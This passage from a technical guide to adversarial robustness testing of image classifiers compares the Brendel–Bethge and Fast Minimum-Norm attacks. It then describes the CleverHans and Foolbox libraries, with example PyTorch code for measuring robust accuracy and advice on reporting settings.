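Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images for each of six networks, five of them with a defence. They ran every attack five times per image with up to 96 combinations of settings, and kept the best result. The table gives median perturbation sizes for untargeted attacks. The paper's l0 and l1 figures appear to be averages over all input values, so I multiplied them by the number of values.

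| Network | l2: DDN | l2: Brendel–Bethge | l1: EAD | l1: Brendel–Bethge | l0: JSMA | l0: Brendel–Bethge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained on l∞ attacks | 1.59 | 1.15 | 15.1 | 3.0 | 179 | 56 |
| MNIST, provable defence | 1.95 | 1.62 | 18.4 | 5.5 | 115 | 49 |
| MNIST, defensive distillation | 1.07 | 1.07 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 65 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on l∞ attacks | 0.73 | 0.72 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 107 | 7 |
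| Small ImageNet images, logit pairing | 0.15 | 0.09 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 80 | 3 |
| ImageNet, no defence | 0.24 | 0.13 | – | – | – | – |

The l2 advantage is large on the first network, where the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a median perturbation of 3.24, and negligible on the distilled network and on CIFAR-10. The l0 advantage is less impressive than it looks because JSMA was a weak baseline and the experiment left out Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack. Brendel–Bethge's own l0 result on the first network was also far from the minimum. Pintor and colleagues later ran the same attack on a network with the same design and training and got a median of 8 changed values instead of 56.

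### The claim of almost no tuning

Brendel and colleagues write that their attacks "require virtually no hyperparameter tuning". They treat only the size of the trust region as a hyperparameter. Using one value instead of eight made the attack about 4% worse, and moving the best value up or down by a factor of 100 made it less than 15% worse. A tenfold change to the Carlini–Wagner attack's learning rate made that attack almost 50% worse.

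Repeating the attack mattered more. With one setting and one run instead of five, performance fell by 15% to 19%, about as much as for PGD and Carlini–Wagner. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper (2019) questioned whether tolerance to changes in the learning rate was so important, since the starting perturbation and the number of iterations also matter.

The tests also covered only l2 and l∞, and the claim does not hold up well for the sparse norms. Pintor and colleagues compared using the best settings for each image with using the same settings for all images. On the l∞-trained MNIST network, switching to shared settings raised Brendel–Bethge's median distance from 1.34 to 1.82 in l2, from 5.8 to 49.8 in l1, and from 8 to 152 in l0. Part of the increase may come from the starting image, because the per-image method also kept the best of several random starts.

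### Finding a starting image

The Brendel–Bethge attack must start from a misclassified image. In their experiments, Brendel and colleagues used the nearest real image, by l2 distance, that the network assigned to another class. If the user supplies no starting image, their published algorithm instead draws uniform noise until the classifier mislabels a sample.

Some networks rarely give noise a different label from the original image. The usage notes for *brendel bethge attack*, a collection of examples for the attack, warn that the noise search sometimes fails, which makes the whole attack fail. They recommend DatasetAttack, a Foolbox routine that picks starting images from a set of ordinary photographs or digits.

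With its default start, the attack can fail on most images. In Cinà and colleagues' σ-zero experiments, the l0 version with this start succeeded on 14.7% of images for an l∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, even with no limit on the number of changed values. Roughly ten percentage points of that came from images the network already misclassified. Starting from DatasetAttack instead raised success to 100% on this network, and from below 30% to 100% on two l1-trained networks.

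Croce and Hein made the same change for their l1 runs, starting from CIFAR-100 images, whose classes differ from those in CIFAR-10. They found that starting from CIFAR-10 images worked no better. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) left the attack out of its comparison because the official code kept crashing.

A real image guarantees a starting point, but it may be a poor one. On an MNIST network where noise always provided a starting point, Cinà and colleagues got a median of 18 changed values when starting from noise and 89 when using DatasetAttack. The choice of image may also explain why two l1 results differ. On the l∞-trained MNIST network, Brendel and colleagues reported a median l1 distance of about 3.0 when starting from the nearest image, while Pintor and colleagues got 5.8 when starting from random images of another class. The two teams also used different settings,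 so the starting image is only one possible cause.

### Fast Minimum-Norm: adjusting the budget

DDN is the l2 attack that lengthens or shortens its perturbation by 5% at a time. FMN extends it to the other norms. Each FMN iteration first changes the budget ε and then the perturbation δ.

1. Compute the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit, and the gap's gradient g.
2. Update the budget:
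   - If the attack has not yet found an adversarial image, set ε to the current size of δ plus gap/‖g‖_q, where q is the dual norm. This is the linear classifier's distance to the boundary.
   - If the current image is adversarial, reduce ε by a factor of 1 − γ, or to the size of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.
   - If the current image is not adversarial but an earlier one was, increase ε by a factor of 1 + γ.
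3. Move δ by a step of l2 length α in the direction that closes the gap.
4. Project δ onto the ball of size ε, then clip the image to the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose the gap after moving a distance r in the best direction is 2 − 5r − 2r², so the boundary is at r ≈ 0.351. The initial slope is −5, so the first budget is 2/5 = 0.4. If γ = 0.05 and the perturbation's norm always equals the budget, the run continues as follows.

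| Iteration | Budget ε | Gap | Adversarial? | Next budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | −0.320 | yes | 5% smaller |
| 2 | 0.380 | −0.189 | yes | 5% smaller |
| 3 | 0.361 | −0.066 | yes | 5% smaller |
| 4 | 0.343 | 0.050 | no | 5% larger |
| 5 | 0.360 | −0.060 | yes | 5% smaller |
| 6 | 0.342 | 0.055 | no | 5% larger |
| 7 | 0.359 | −0.054 | yes | 5% smaller |

From here the budget jumps back and forth across the boundary. DDN keeps γ fixed, but FMN reduces it along a cosine curve so that the jumps get smaller:

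γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K))

Here k is the current iteration and K is the total number of iterations. If γ falls from 0.05 to 0.0001 over 1,000 iterations, it is still about 0.05 at iteration 50, then 0.025 at iteration 500 and 0.0013 at iteration 900. The step size α follows the same kind of curve.

The first budget estimate mainly saves time. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) dropped it in *HO-FMN*, a version of the attack with automated tuning, and began with an unlimited budget. They found that this slowed the early iterations but made little difference to the final result.

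### The projection for each norm

Only FMN's budget estimate and projection depend on the norm. For l1, l2 and l∞, FMN uses the same basic projections as PGD. For l0, it keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero. An implementation has to round the l0 budget, since a 5% change to a budget of ten values is half a value.

DDN always rescales δ to have norm exactly ε, even when δ is shorter. Pintor and colleagues argue that this hurts the attack in the sparse norms by making it harder to explore nearby perturbations, so FMN only shortens δ when its norm exceeds ε and never lengthens it to reach ε. FMN also replaces DDN's cross-entropy loss with the logit gap, which is less likely to saturate.

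FMN's simplicity leads to two weaknesses. In l1, it projects onto the ball and then clips to the box, the same two-stage method that wastes part of the budget in SLIDE. In l0, its projection favours changes that are already large, as PGD-l0's does, which makes it hard to bring in a better pixel. Attacks designed for a single norm, such as σ-zero, can therefore improve on FMN.

### Median distances and run times

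Pintor and colleagues tested four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, with 1,000 images from each dataset and about 1,000 queries per run. The table gives median distances for untargeted attacks on four of the networks. The first number is the median with the best settings for each image, and the number in brackets is the median with the same settings for all images.

| Network | l0: Brendel–Bethge | l0: FMN | l1: Brendel–Bethge | l1: FMN | l2: Brendel–Bethge | l2: FMN |
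|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no defence | 7 (12) | 7 (9) | 6.26 (10.60) | 5.57 (7.13) | 1.43 (1.75) | 1.41 (1.61) |
| MNIST, trained on l∞ attacks | 8 (152) | 9 (33) | 5.81 (49.83) | 2.95 (4.18) | 1.34 (1.82) | 1.23 (1.42) |
| MNIST, certified l∞ defence | 94 (145) | 5 (15) | 5.44 (46.99) | 1.96 (4.99) | 1.61 (4.57) | 0.94 (1.56) |
| CIFAR-10, trained on l2 attacks | 13 (32) | 14 (16) | 8.62 (17.13) | 8.26 (9.52) | 0.91 (1.10) | 0.91 (0.91) |

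The two attacks often perform similarly when carefully tuned, and FMN's clearest lead is in l1. FMN does better in every column when each attack is run with one choice of settings, as most people do. Bad settings can still worsen FMN's results, though. Its l0 median on the l∞-trained MNIST network rose from 9 to 33.

For l2, FMN offers little improvement over DDN. With shared settings, FMN and DDN had median perturbation sizes of 0.67 and 0.66 on an l∞-trained CIFAR-10 network. DDN did better on the certified MNIST network, with a median of 1.15 against FMN's 1.56.

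Run time depends on how long each query takes and how many queries the attack needs. The next table gives both for the l∞-trained CIFAR-10 network. The last two columns show the number of queries an attack needs to get within 10% of its own final distance.

| Norm | Brendel–Bethge, ms per query | FMN, ms per query | Brendel–Bethge, queries | FMN, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | 46.5 | 26.3 | 497 | 48 |
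| l1 | 32.6 | 27.3 | 674 | 48 |
| l2 | 26.6 | 24.9 | 22 | 28 |

Multiplying the two shows that FMN is about 18 times as fast as Brendel–Bethge in l0 and 17 times as fast in l1, but slightly slower in l2. Brendel and colleagues wrote that solving the trust-region problem adds little to the run time. Here that is true for l2 but not for l0. In targeted attacks on MNIST, where querying the network itself takes little time, Brendel–Bethge's l0 version took up to 13 times as long per query as FMN.

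FMN does not always converge first. On the l∞-trained MNIST network it needed 94 queries in l2, compared with 24 for Brendel–Bethge.

Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD on two undefended ImageNet networks, with 1,000 queries each. On a ResNet-18, FMN succeeded on 38.4% of images within an l1 budget of 1, compared with 31.4% for PGD. Within an l2 budget of 0.15, FMN succeeded on 65.8% and PGD on 61.7%. PGD only had to work at one known budget, which is easier, so its lower success rates suggest that its steps suited these networks poorly.

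### Where each attack fails

FMN usually starts from the original image, so it depends on the gradient there. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images explain why FMN sometimes did worse than DDN or Brendel–Bethge on robust MNIST networks. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* reports more serious failures. Across four MNIST networks, with no limit on perturbation size, FMN's l1 success rate averaged only 69.9% with 100 iterations and 95.4% with 1,000. The paper attributes the shortfall from 100% at 1,000 iterations to a network with a certified defence. Foolbox runs FMN for 100 iterations by default, so a user who keeps that setting could mistake such failures for robustness.

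FMN can also start from a misclassified image. It then bisects towards the original for ten steps, as Brendel–Bethge does, and adjusts the budget from there. This avoids the flat region, but the user has to find a suitable image, as with Brendel–Bethge, which cannot run without one.

Brendel–Bethge avoids the region around the original image, but it still needs useful gradients at the decision boundary, so gradient masking can weaken it. On the k-winners-take-all network, which masks its gradients, Croce and Hein measured 72.6% robust accuracy under the l1 version, compared with 20.2% under l1-Square Attack. Splitting a larger budget into restarts lowered the Brendel–Bethge figure only to 59.3%. On the other eleven networks, the same restarts brought Brendel–Bethge within 2.2 points of the full l1-AutoAttack, and on one it did slightly better.

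FMN is more practical than Brendel–Bethge for large tests, and Shirian and colleagues still used it in 2026. Brendel–Bethge often finds sparser perturbations when it starts from a real image, but it can take minutes per ImageNet image.

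## CleverHans: reference implementations of attacks

High robust accuracy can mean that the model is robust or that the attack is badly implemented. If two teams each write their own version of PGD, a gap between their results could come from the models or from the attack code. Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel and others started CleverHans in 2016 so that researchers could all use the same public code. They named it after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but had only learned to respond to cues from the people around him.

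*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri et al., 2016, revised 2018) argues that benchmark results from different implementations are not comparable. It also says that a model that scores well when tested with the library is robust. This second claim is too strong, because shared code makes a badly written attack less likely, but a correctly written one can still fail because of gradient masking, an unsuitable loss or too few steps. For example, the fast gradient sign method failed against defensive distillation even though its code had no bug.

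### From TensorFlow to three frameworks

The first release, in September 2016, contained one attack, the fast gradient sign method, written for Google's TensorFlow framework. Version 1.0.0 followed two months later and added JSMA. It also fixed two bugs of the kind the library was built to prevent. According to CleverHans' *Releases*, one had weakened both model training and the attacks, and the other could make accuracy look too high.

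Version 2.0.0 (2017) gave all attacks a common interface and added the Carlini–Wagner attack. Version 3.0.0 (2018) added plotting tools, a dataset module and a collection of models. It also made many attacks stronger, so the maintainers warned users not to compare its results with those from 2.x.

The maintainers then narrowed the library again. In an older README, preserved on the open-source project index Ecosyste.ms, they announced a return to the "initial principle" of reference attacks. The result was v4.0.0, a rewrite for PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow 2, dated 24 July 2021 on Snyk's *cleverhans* page.

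The rewrite also made the attacks simpler to call. In the TensorFlow 1 versions, the user wraps the network in a model object, creates an attack object and calls its `generate()` method. This returns a symbolic tensor that TensorFlow must evaluate to produce the attacked images. In the PyTorch version of v4, each attack is a function that takes a model and a batch of images and returns the attacked batch.

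### Attacks by version

The table lists the main l0, l1 and l2 attacks in three of the TensorFlow 1 releases. "Iterative gradient attacks" covers PGD and closely related methods, including one with momentum.

| Norm | v1.0.0 (2016) | v2.1.0 (2018) | v3.1.0 (last for TensorFlow 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | JSMA | JSMA | JSMA |
| l1 | none | Fast gradient method, iterative gradient attacks, EAD | Fast gradient method, EAD, sparse l1 descent |
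| l2 | none | Fast gradient method, iterative gradient attacks, L-BFGS, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner | The same, plus HopSkipJump |

HopSkipJump is a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label. It estimates the gradient at the decision boundary and needs fewer queries than the Boundary Attack.

The PyTorch code in v4 includes the fast gradient method, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner l2 attack, but the rewrite left out JSMA, EAD and DeepFool for all three frameworks. The old implementations are still in the repository's `cleverhans_v3.1.0` directory. Running them requires TensorFlow 1, which needs Python 3.7 or older.

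In v3.1.0, the user could also pass any loss function to PGD, including a logit difference. The PyTorch PGD function always uses cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a network's logits are very large.

### How the code handles l1

The fast gradient method and PGD support l∞ and l2 in every version that offers a choice of norm, but their handling of l1 has changed twice.

In v2.1.0, both accept the l1 norm. For an l1 step, the CleverHans code for the momentum attack divides the accumulated gradient by its l1 norm, then multiplies by the step size. For a gradient of (3, 2, −1) and a step size of 0.6, the step is (0.3, 0.2, −0.1), with a predicted rise in the loss of 1.4. This is not the steepest step of that l1 length, which is (0.6, 0, 0), with a predicted rise of 1.8.

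Under l1, the fast gradient method in v3.1.0 takes the steepest step, which changes only one value. This makes it a poor building block for PGD, so PGD stops with an error if the user selects l1. The error message recommends the sparse l1 descent attack instead. However, the PGD documentation still lists 1 as a possible norm, and l1 passes the settings check before the error occurs.

Sparse l1 descent is Tramèr and Boneh's SLIDE, which spreads each l1 step over a fixed share of the image's values. In CleverHans' *attacks module*, the defaults are a budget of 10 and 20 steps of size 1, each changing the values with the top 1% of gradients. On CIFAR-10, each step changes about 31 values by 0.03 each.

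- Tramèr and Boneh ran the attack for up to 1,000 steps, so 20 may be too few for a serious test.
- The library skips values that have no room left to move, as the original SLIDE does, only if the user sets `clip_grad=True`.
- The user can set a different percentile for each image, which makes it possible to vary the sparsity at random during adversarial training, as Tramèr and Boneh did.

Even with good settings, it is usually a weaker l1 test than APGD-l1, Croce and Hein's attack that accounts for the box constraint.

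In v4, PyTorch PGD again raises an error for l1. A strong l1 version would first need rigorous testing, according to the error message in *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.projected_gradient_descent*, an adapted copy maintained by the French research institute IRT SystemX.

The helper function that projects the perturbation also raises an error for l1, according to code quoted in a GitHub bug report about a memory leak. A few unreachable lines after the error would have scaled down every entry by the same factor. With a budget of 0.5, they would have turned the earlier toy perturbation (0.6, 0, −0.3, 0.1) into (0.3, 0, −0.15, 0.05). The correct l1 projection, (0.4, 0, −0.1, 0), is closer to the original perturbation, so raising an error is better than returning the wrong projection unnoticed.

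### Testing a PyTorch model with l2-PGD

The following code measures the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network at the usual l2 budget of 0.5. It assumes that `test_loader` supplies batches of images with pixel values from 0 to 1, along with their true labels.

```python
import torch
from cleverhans.torch.attacks.projected_gradient_descent import (
    projected_gradient_descent)

model = torch.jit.load("cifar10_model.pt").eval()
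robust, total = 0, 0

for x, y in test_loader:
    x_adv = projected_gradient_descent(
        model, x, eps=0.5, eps_iter=0.1, nb_iter=50, norm=2,
        clip_min=0.0, clip_max=1.0, y=y, rand_init=True)
    with torch.no_grad():
        robust += (model(x_adv).argmax(1) == y).sum().item()
    total += len(y)

print(robust / total)
```

The call to `eval()` puts the network in test mode, so layers such as dropout stop behaving randomly. For each batch, the attack adds a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to every input value and shrinks this perturbation to fit the budget. It then runs 50 PGD steps, each with an l2 length of 0.1. After each step it clips the image to the valid range, projects the perturbation back into the budget and clips again.

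The initial random change has an l2 length of about 16 on CIFAR-10, so shrinking it to 0.5 puts the starting point on the surface of the l2 ball, unless clipping to the valid range moves it. The 50 steps have a combined length of 5, ten times the budget, which is more than enough to move to a different part of the ball. The function rejects a step size larger than the budget.

If the network classifies 920 of 1,000 images correctly before the attack and 560 afterwards, its robust accuracy under this attack is 56%, though its true robust accuracy may be lower.

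The argument `y=y` is easy to forget. Without it, the function uses the network's own predictions as the labels to attack. If the network already misclassifies a cat as a dog, the attack moves the image away from "dog" and may change the prediction to "cat". The last lines of the code would then count the image as robust, although the network misclassifies the original. According to the CleverHans documentation, the default exists to avoid "label leaking", in which an attack that uses the true label can reveal it through the perturbation. This is a concern in adversarial training, but a robustness test should use the true labels.

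Another common mistake is to set the attack's budget on the wrong pixel scale. Many networks expect normalised inputs, which are computed by subtracting a mean from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the attack runs on normalised images, a budget of 0.5 allows an l2 change of only 0.125 on the original scale. The test would then use a quarter of the intended budget and make the network look too robust. Putting the normalisation inside the model avoids this, because the attack can then work with pixel values from 0 to 1.

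The function does not restart or keep the best point it has visited. For a stronger test, the user can run it several times on each image and count the image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after every run.

### What to report with a result

The reporting rules have barely changed since CleverHans v1.0.0. Researchers should use a numbered release and report its version, the name of the attack and every setting that affects the attack. To compare a result with an earlier paper, they should use the version used in that paper. Otherwise they should use the latest release.

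Papernot and colleagues' technical report describes a three-part version number, such as 2.1.0, that indicates which benchmark results are comparable. The first number goes up whenever a bug fix changes benchmark results, even if users can call the attack exactly as before. Results from 2.0.0 and 2.1.0 should therefore be comparable, while those from 2.1.0 and 3.0.0 are not. Reporting all three numbers is still safer, since v3.0.1 fixed a bug in PGD's budget argument without changing the first number.

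Users need to report settings even when they keep the defaults, because the defaults have also changed between versions. In v2.1.0, the `MadryEtAl` attack takes 40 steps of size 0.01, as Mądry and colleagues did on MNIST. In v3.1.0, it takes 10 steps of size 0.05. The default l1 weight β in EAD rose from 0.001 in v2.1.0 to 0.01 in v3.1.0. A larger β usually gives a smaller l1 distance.

Some defaults also differ a lot from the settings in the original papers. JSMA may change every value in the image, whereas the original paper stopped at 14.5% of the pixels. The Carlini–Wagner attack runs at most 5,000 optimisation steps per image, against 200,000 when Carlini and Wagner compared loss functions. Naming the CleverHans implementation is therefore not enough for anyone to repeat the test.

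The README's sample sentence gives the version, the attack, a budget of 0.3 and an accuracy of 71.3%. The same accuracy appears in the samples for v1.0.0, v2.1.0 and v4.0.0, so it is a placeholder and not a measurement. The technical report asks for more, including the model family and how the researcher prepared the data, since the library leaves both to the user. For the PyTorch test above, a complete description might read:

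> The model's robust accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images was 56% under l2-PGD from CleverHans v4.0.0 (PyTorch). The attack used ε = 0.5, 50 steps of size 0.1, one random start, cross-entropy loss and true labels. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the model normalised them internally.

The network's architecture, its training method and its accuracy without an attack belong beside it.

### Maintenance and use in 2026

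CleverHans is still available, but nobody seems to be developing it. Ecosyste.ms figures from around October 2025 show no commits in the preceding year, 45 open issues and one new pull request. The latest release on PyPI is v4.0.0, from July 2021. The README names the CleverHans Lab at the University of Toronto as the maintainer and describes the library as "under continual development", but the newest versions it lists as tested are Python 3.6, PyTorch 1.7, JAX 0.2 and TensorFlow 2.4.

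A GitHub bug report describes a memory problem that affects l2 attacks in PyTorch. Memory use kept growing when a loop called the projection function, and the user who reported it suggested replacing an in-place multiplication of the perturbation with an ordinary one. Another user would have fixed it, but complained that an earlier pull request had waited six months for a review. Researchers who rely on the library will probably have to make such repairs themselves.

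People still use CleverHans. The package had about 1,700 downloads in the month before the Ecosyste.ms count, and the repository had more than 6,300 stars. Its short PyTorch functions are good for learning how an attack works and for quickly checking, under l∞ or l2, that a new defence has at least some effect. The old releases are still needed to reproduce papers that used them.

CleverHans is a poor choice as the only test of a new robustness claim. It has no l0 attack for current frameworks, and its PyTorch PGD uses a fixed step size and a single loss. A defence that withstands its attacks should still be tested with a stronger suite such as AutoAttack, which includes a black-box attack.

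## Foolbox: one interface for many models and norms

Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen released Foolbox in 2017, when CleverHans supported only TensorFlow. Foolbox worked with PyTorch, TensorFlow, Theano and several other frameworks from the start. They built it around the size of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label, averaged over many images, which they argue is the most comparable measure of robustness (Rauber, Brendel and Bethge, 2017).

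Any single attack may miss the smallest perturbation that fools a network, so Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible on each image and keeping the smallest perturbation found. If three attacks succeed at distances of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, the estimate for that image is 0.4. Running many attacks was hard in 2017 because the code for most of them was either unavailable or tied to one framework.

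The early attacks also tuned their settings automatically. Foolbox's fast gradient sign method, for example, searched for the smallest step that changed the label, so the user didn't have to choose a perturbation budget. Slower attacks tuned only some of their settings, to save computation.

The units in Foolbox results depend on the version. The 2017 version divided every pixel value by the width of its valid range, then reported a mean squared or mean absolute change instead of an l2 or l1 norm. On CIFAR-10, an l2 perturbation of 0.5 has a mean squared change of 0.25/3,072, or about 0.00008, and an l1 perturbation of 12 has a mean absolute change of about 0.004. Version 3 uses the ordinary norms.

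### The 2020 rewrite

The first two versions of Foolbox supported many frameworks by passing everything through NumPy, Python's standard array library. *EagerPy* (Rauber, Bethge and Brendel, 2020) explains why this was slow. NumPy runs on the computer's main processor, while the network usually runs on a graphics card, so data has to be copied between them. A 50-step PGD run needs at least 100 such transfers, one in each direction per step, and the attack's own arithmetic runs on the slower processor. Version 1 also attacked only one image at a time. Version 2 added batches for most attacks but still used NumPy.

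EagerPy wraps a framework's own array in a thin object and passes each operation on to that framework, so a PyTorch array on a graphics card stays there. Gradients were the hardest part to unify. PyTorch stores them on the array after a backward pass, TensorFlow records operations on a "tape", and JAX turns a function into a second function that computes its gradient. EagerPy uses JAX's style for all three. Given the sum of squares and the input (1, 2, 3), its `value_and_grad` function returns the value 14 and the gradient (2, 4, 6) in all three frameworks.

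Version 3 began as an experimental extension and became the main library in 2020. Rauber, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Foolbox Native* as the first robustness library that is both fast and framework-independent. They rewrote every attack so that the same code works with PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX.

Neither 2020 paper gives a speed measurement. The EagerPy paper describes the overhead as "virtually" nothing. Foolbox's README describes version 3 as "much faster" than versions 1 and 2 and refers to a comparison in the code repository. The explanation makes a large gain plausible, but its size must depend on the network, because copying data matters less when each forward pass takes a long time.

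### The model wrapper

Before attacking a network, the user wraps it in an object such as `PyTorchModel`, which needs two pieces of information besides the network itself:

- `bounds` gives the lowest and highest valid pixel values, usually 0 and 1 or 0 and 255. The attack uses them for the box constraint.
- `preprocessing` gives the mean and standard deviation that the network expects the user to normalise with. The wrapper normalises the images just before the network runs.

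The attack therefore works on ordinary images, and the gradient passes back through the normalisation. Foolbox has similar wrappers for TensorFlow, JAX and NumPy. NumPy can't compute gradients automatically, so its wrapper suits attacks that need only the model's output.

### Budgets and the three outputs

The user calls an attack with the wrapped model, a batch of images, their true labels and a list of budgets. Because the call includes the labels, the user can't accidentally attack the network's own predictions, as happens in CleverHans when someone leaves out `y`. For a targeted attack, the user replaces the labels with a criterion that specifies the target.

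A fixed-budget attack such as PGD runs once for every budget in the list. A minimum-norm attack such as DDN runs once in total, and Foolbox then compares its result with each budget. Both kinds return the same three things, which Foolbox's *Adding Adversarial Attacks*, a guide for developers, defines:

1. the raw images that the attack produced, one batch per budget
2. the same images with each perturbation cut down to the budget
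3. a table of true and false values, with a row for each budget and a column for each image, marking where the clipped image fools the network

Suppose DDN fools the network on one image at an l2 distance of 0.41, and the budgets are 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The raw result is the same for all four budgets. The clipped perturbations have lengths of 0.125, 0.25, 0.41 and 0.41. Only the last two still fool the network, so the flags are false, false, true and true.

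Robust accuracy should come from the success flags or the clipped images, because a raw image may exceed the budget. Foolbox's official example, *single_attack_pytorch_resnet18.py*, computes it both ways as a check. It runs an l∞ version of PGD at 13 budgets with 40 steps each, for a total of 520 steps per image.

### The attacks and their defaults

The table lists the main l0, l1 and l2 attacks in Foolbox's documentation. A decision-based attack sees only the predicted label.

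| Norm | Attack | Access | Type | Default steps | Default step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | Brendel–Bethge | gradient | minimum-norm | 1,000 | 0.001 at first |
| l0 | FMN | gradient | minimum-norm | 100 | 1 at first |
| l0 | Pointwise | decision | minimum-norm | no fixed number | none |
| l1 | EAD | gradient | minimum-norm | 9 × 10,000 | 0.01 at first |
| l1 | Brendel–Bethge | gradient | minimum-norm | 1,000 | 0.001 at first |
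| l1 | FMN | gradient | minimum-norm | 100 | 1 at first |
| l2 | Fast gradient method | gradient | fixed-budget | 1 | ε |
| l2 | Basic iterative method | gradient | fixed-budget | 10 | 0.2ε |
| l2 | PGD | gradient | fixed-budget | 50 | 0.025ε |
| l2 | DeepFool | gradient | minimum-norm | 50 | to the estimated boundary |
| l2 | Carlini–Wagner | gradient | minimum-norm | 9 × 10,000 | 0.01 |
| l2 | DDN | gradient | minimum-norm | 100 | length changes by 5% |
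| l2 | Brendel–Bethge | gradient | minimum-norm | 1,000 | 0.001 at first |
| l2 | FMN | gradient | minimum-norm | 100 | 1 at first |
| l2 | Boundary Attack | decision | minimum-norm | 25,000 | 0.01 at first |

Foolbox also includes HopSkipJump, another decision-based attack. The Pointwise attack starts from a misclassified image and moves its values one at a time back towards those of the original image, using a binary search for each.

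With Foolbox's default settings, the Carlini–Wagner attack may take 90,000 steps per image, compared with 5,000 in CleverHans. EAD may take as many, and its default l1 weight β is 0.01, ten times the value in Chen and colleagues' main experiments. EAD also selects the final image by the elastic-net rule by default. Setting `decision_rule='L1'` makes it select the image with the smallest l1 distance instead.

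By default, PGD takes 50 steps of 0.025ε, which add up to 1.25ε. The l2 ball is 2ε across, so a run that starts near one side can't reach the other. A larger `rel_stepsize` or more steps would let the attack search more of the ball. The relative step size helps when the user passes several budgets, because the steps grow with the budget.

Foolbox also includes attacks that only add random noise, as a baseline. Clipping the noisy image to satisfy the box constraint can make the noise smaller than intended. For example, an image might have values (0.9, 0.5) and the noise might be (0.3, 0.4), which has an l2 length of 0.5. The first value can rise by only 0.1, so after clipping the change is (0.1, 0.4), with a length of 0.41. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) gives a method for finding the scaling factor that produces the right length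 after clipping, and Foolbox's "clipping-aware" noise attacks use this method. Here the factor is about 1.22, and the final change of (0.1, 0.49) has the intended length of 0.5.

Foolbox offers few l0 and l1 attacks. Version 3's documentation does not list JSMA, although the 2017 release had it. It also omits the Carlini–Wagner l0 attack, CornerSearch, PGD-l0, Sparse-RS, σ-zero and Sparse-PGD. For l1, it omits PDPGD and APGD-l1, and it does not list AutoAttack for any norm.

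The documentation lists no fixed-budget l1 attack either, whereas Foolbox 2.3 had an l1 version of the basic iterative method. But the list also omits AdamPGD, which replaces PGD's plain gradient step with the Adam optimiser and appears in ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*. It's therefore worth checking the code for any attack the documentation doesn't list.

### A robust-accuracy curve at four budgets

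The following code tests a CIFAR-10 network with DDN. `test_loader` must supply images with pixel values from 0 to 1, along with their true labels. The means and standard deviations must match those used in training.

```python
import foolbox as fb
import torch

device = "cuda" if torch.cuda.is_available() else "cpu"
net = torch.jit.load("cifar10_model.pt", map_location=device).eval()
norm = dict(mean=[0.491, 0.482, 0.447],
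            std=[0.247, 0.243, 0.262], axis=-3)
model = fb.PyTorchModel(net, bounds=(0, 1), device=device,
                        preprocessing=norm)

attack = fb.attacks.DDNAttack(steps=1000)
budgets = [0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1.0]
fooled, total = torch.zeros(len(budgets)), 0

for x, y in test_loader:
    x, y = x.to(device), y.to(device)
    raw, clipped, success = attack(model, x, y, epsilons=budgets)
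    fooled += success.sum(dim=1).cpu()
    total += len(y)

for eps, acc in zip(budgets, 1 - fooled / total):
    print(f"l2 budget {eps}: {acc.item():.1%}")
```

The wrapper's `axis=-3` setting marks the third dimension from the end as the colour channel, as is usual in PyTorch. Summing `success` along each row counts the images on which the attack succeeded at each budget.

Ten made-up images show how the curve arises. The network misclassifies one of them before any attack, which counts as a distance of 0. For the other nine, DDN finds distances of 0.12, 0.21, 0.33, 0.41, 0.48, 0.62, 0.74, 0.9 and 1.3.

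| l2 budget | Images fooled | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 90% |
| 0.125 | 2 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 40% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |

With DDN, extra budgets take little extra computation, because Foolbox only clips the finished perturbation and classifies the result. PGD must be rerun for each budget. SecML, a separate security library that can call Foolbox's attacks, counted 101 predictions and 100 gradients in one l2 PGD run of 100 steps. At the default of 50 steps, four budgets therefore take about 200 gradients, and a smooth curve with 20 budgets takes about 1,000, as many as the DDN run above.

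Separate PGD runs can also produce a curve that rises. If the run at 0.25 fools the network on an image and the run at 0.5 fails, the image looks robust only at the larger budget, though it can't be, because a perturbation within 0.25 is also within 0.5. The fix is to count an image as fooled at a budget if the attack succeeded at that budget or any smaller one.

### Two mistakes that change the budget

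In Foolbox 3, ε is in the same units as the input images. An apparent copy of the distance code on GitHub subtracts the original image from the attacked one and takes the norm of the difference, without using the bounds. Rescaling the images therefore changes what a given ε means.

**Normalising outside the wrapper.** If the loader above already normalises the images and the user removes `preprocessing` to avoid normalising twice, the budget applies on the normalised scale, as with CleverHans. A budget of 0.5 then allows an l2 change of 0.124 on the original scale if the attack changes only red values, 0.122 if only green and 0.131 if only blue. In the ten-image example, the measured robust accuracy at "0.5" would be 80% instead of 40%.

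Normalised inputs also don't fit the wrapper's bounds, because it takes a single pair for all three channels. Red values run from −1.99 to 2.06, green from −1.98 to 2.13 and blue from −1.71 to 2.11. The narrowest pair that covers every channel, −1.99 to 2.13, lets a blue value fall to −0.07 on the original scale, below the minimum of 0.

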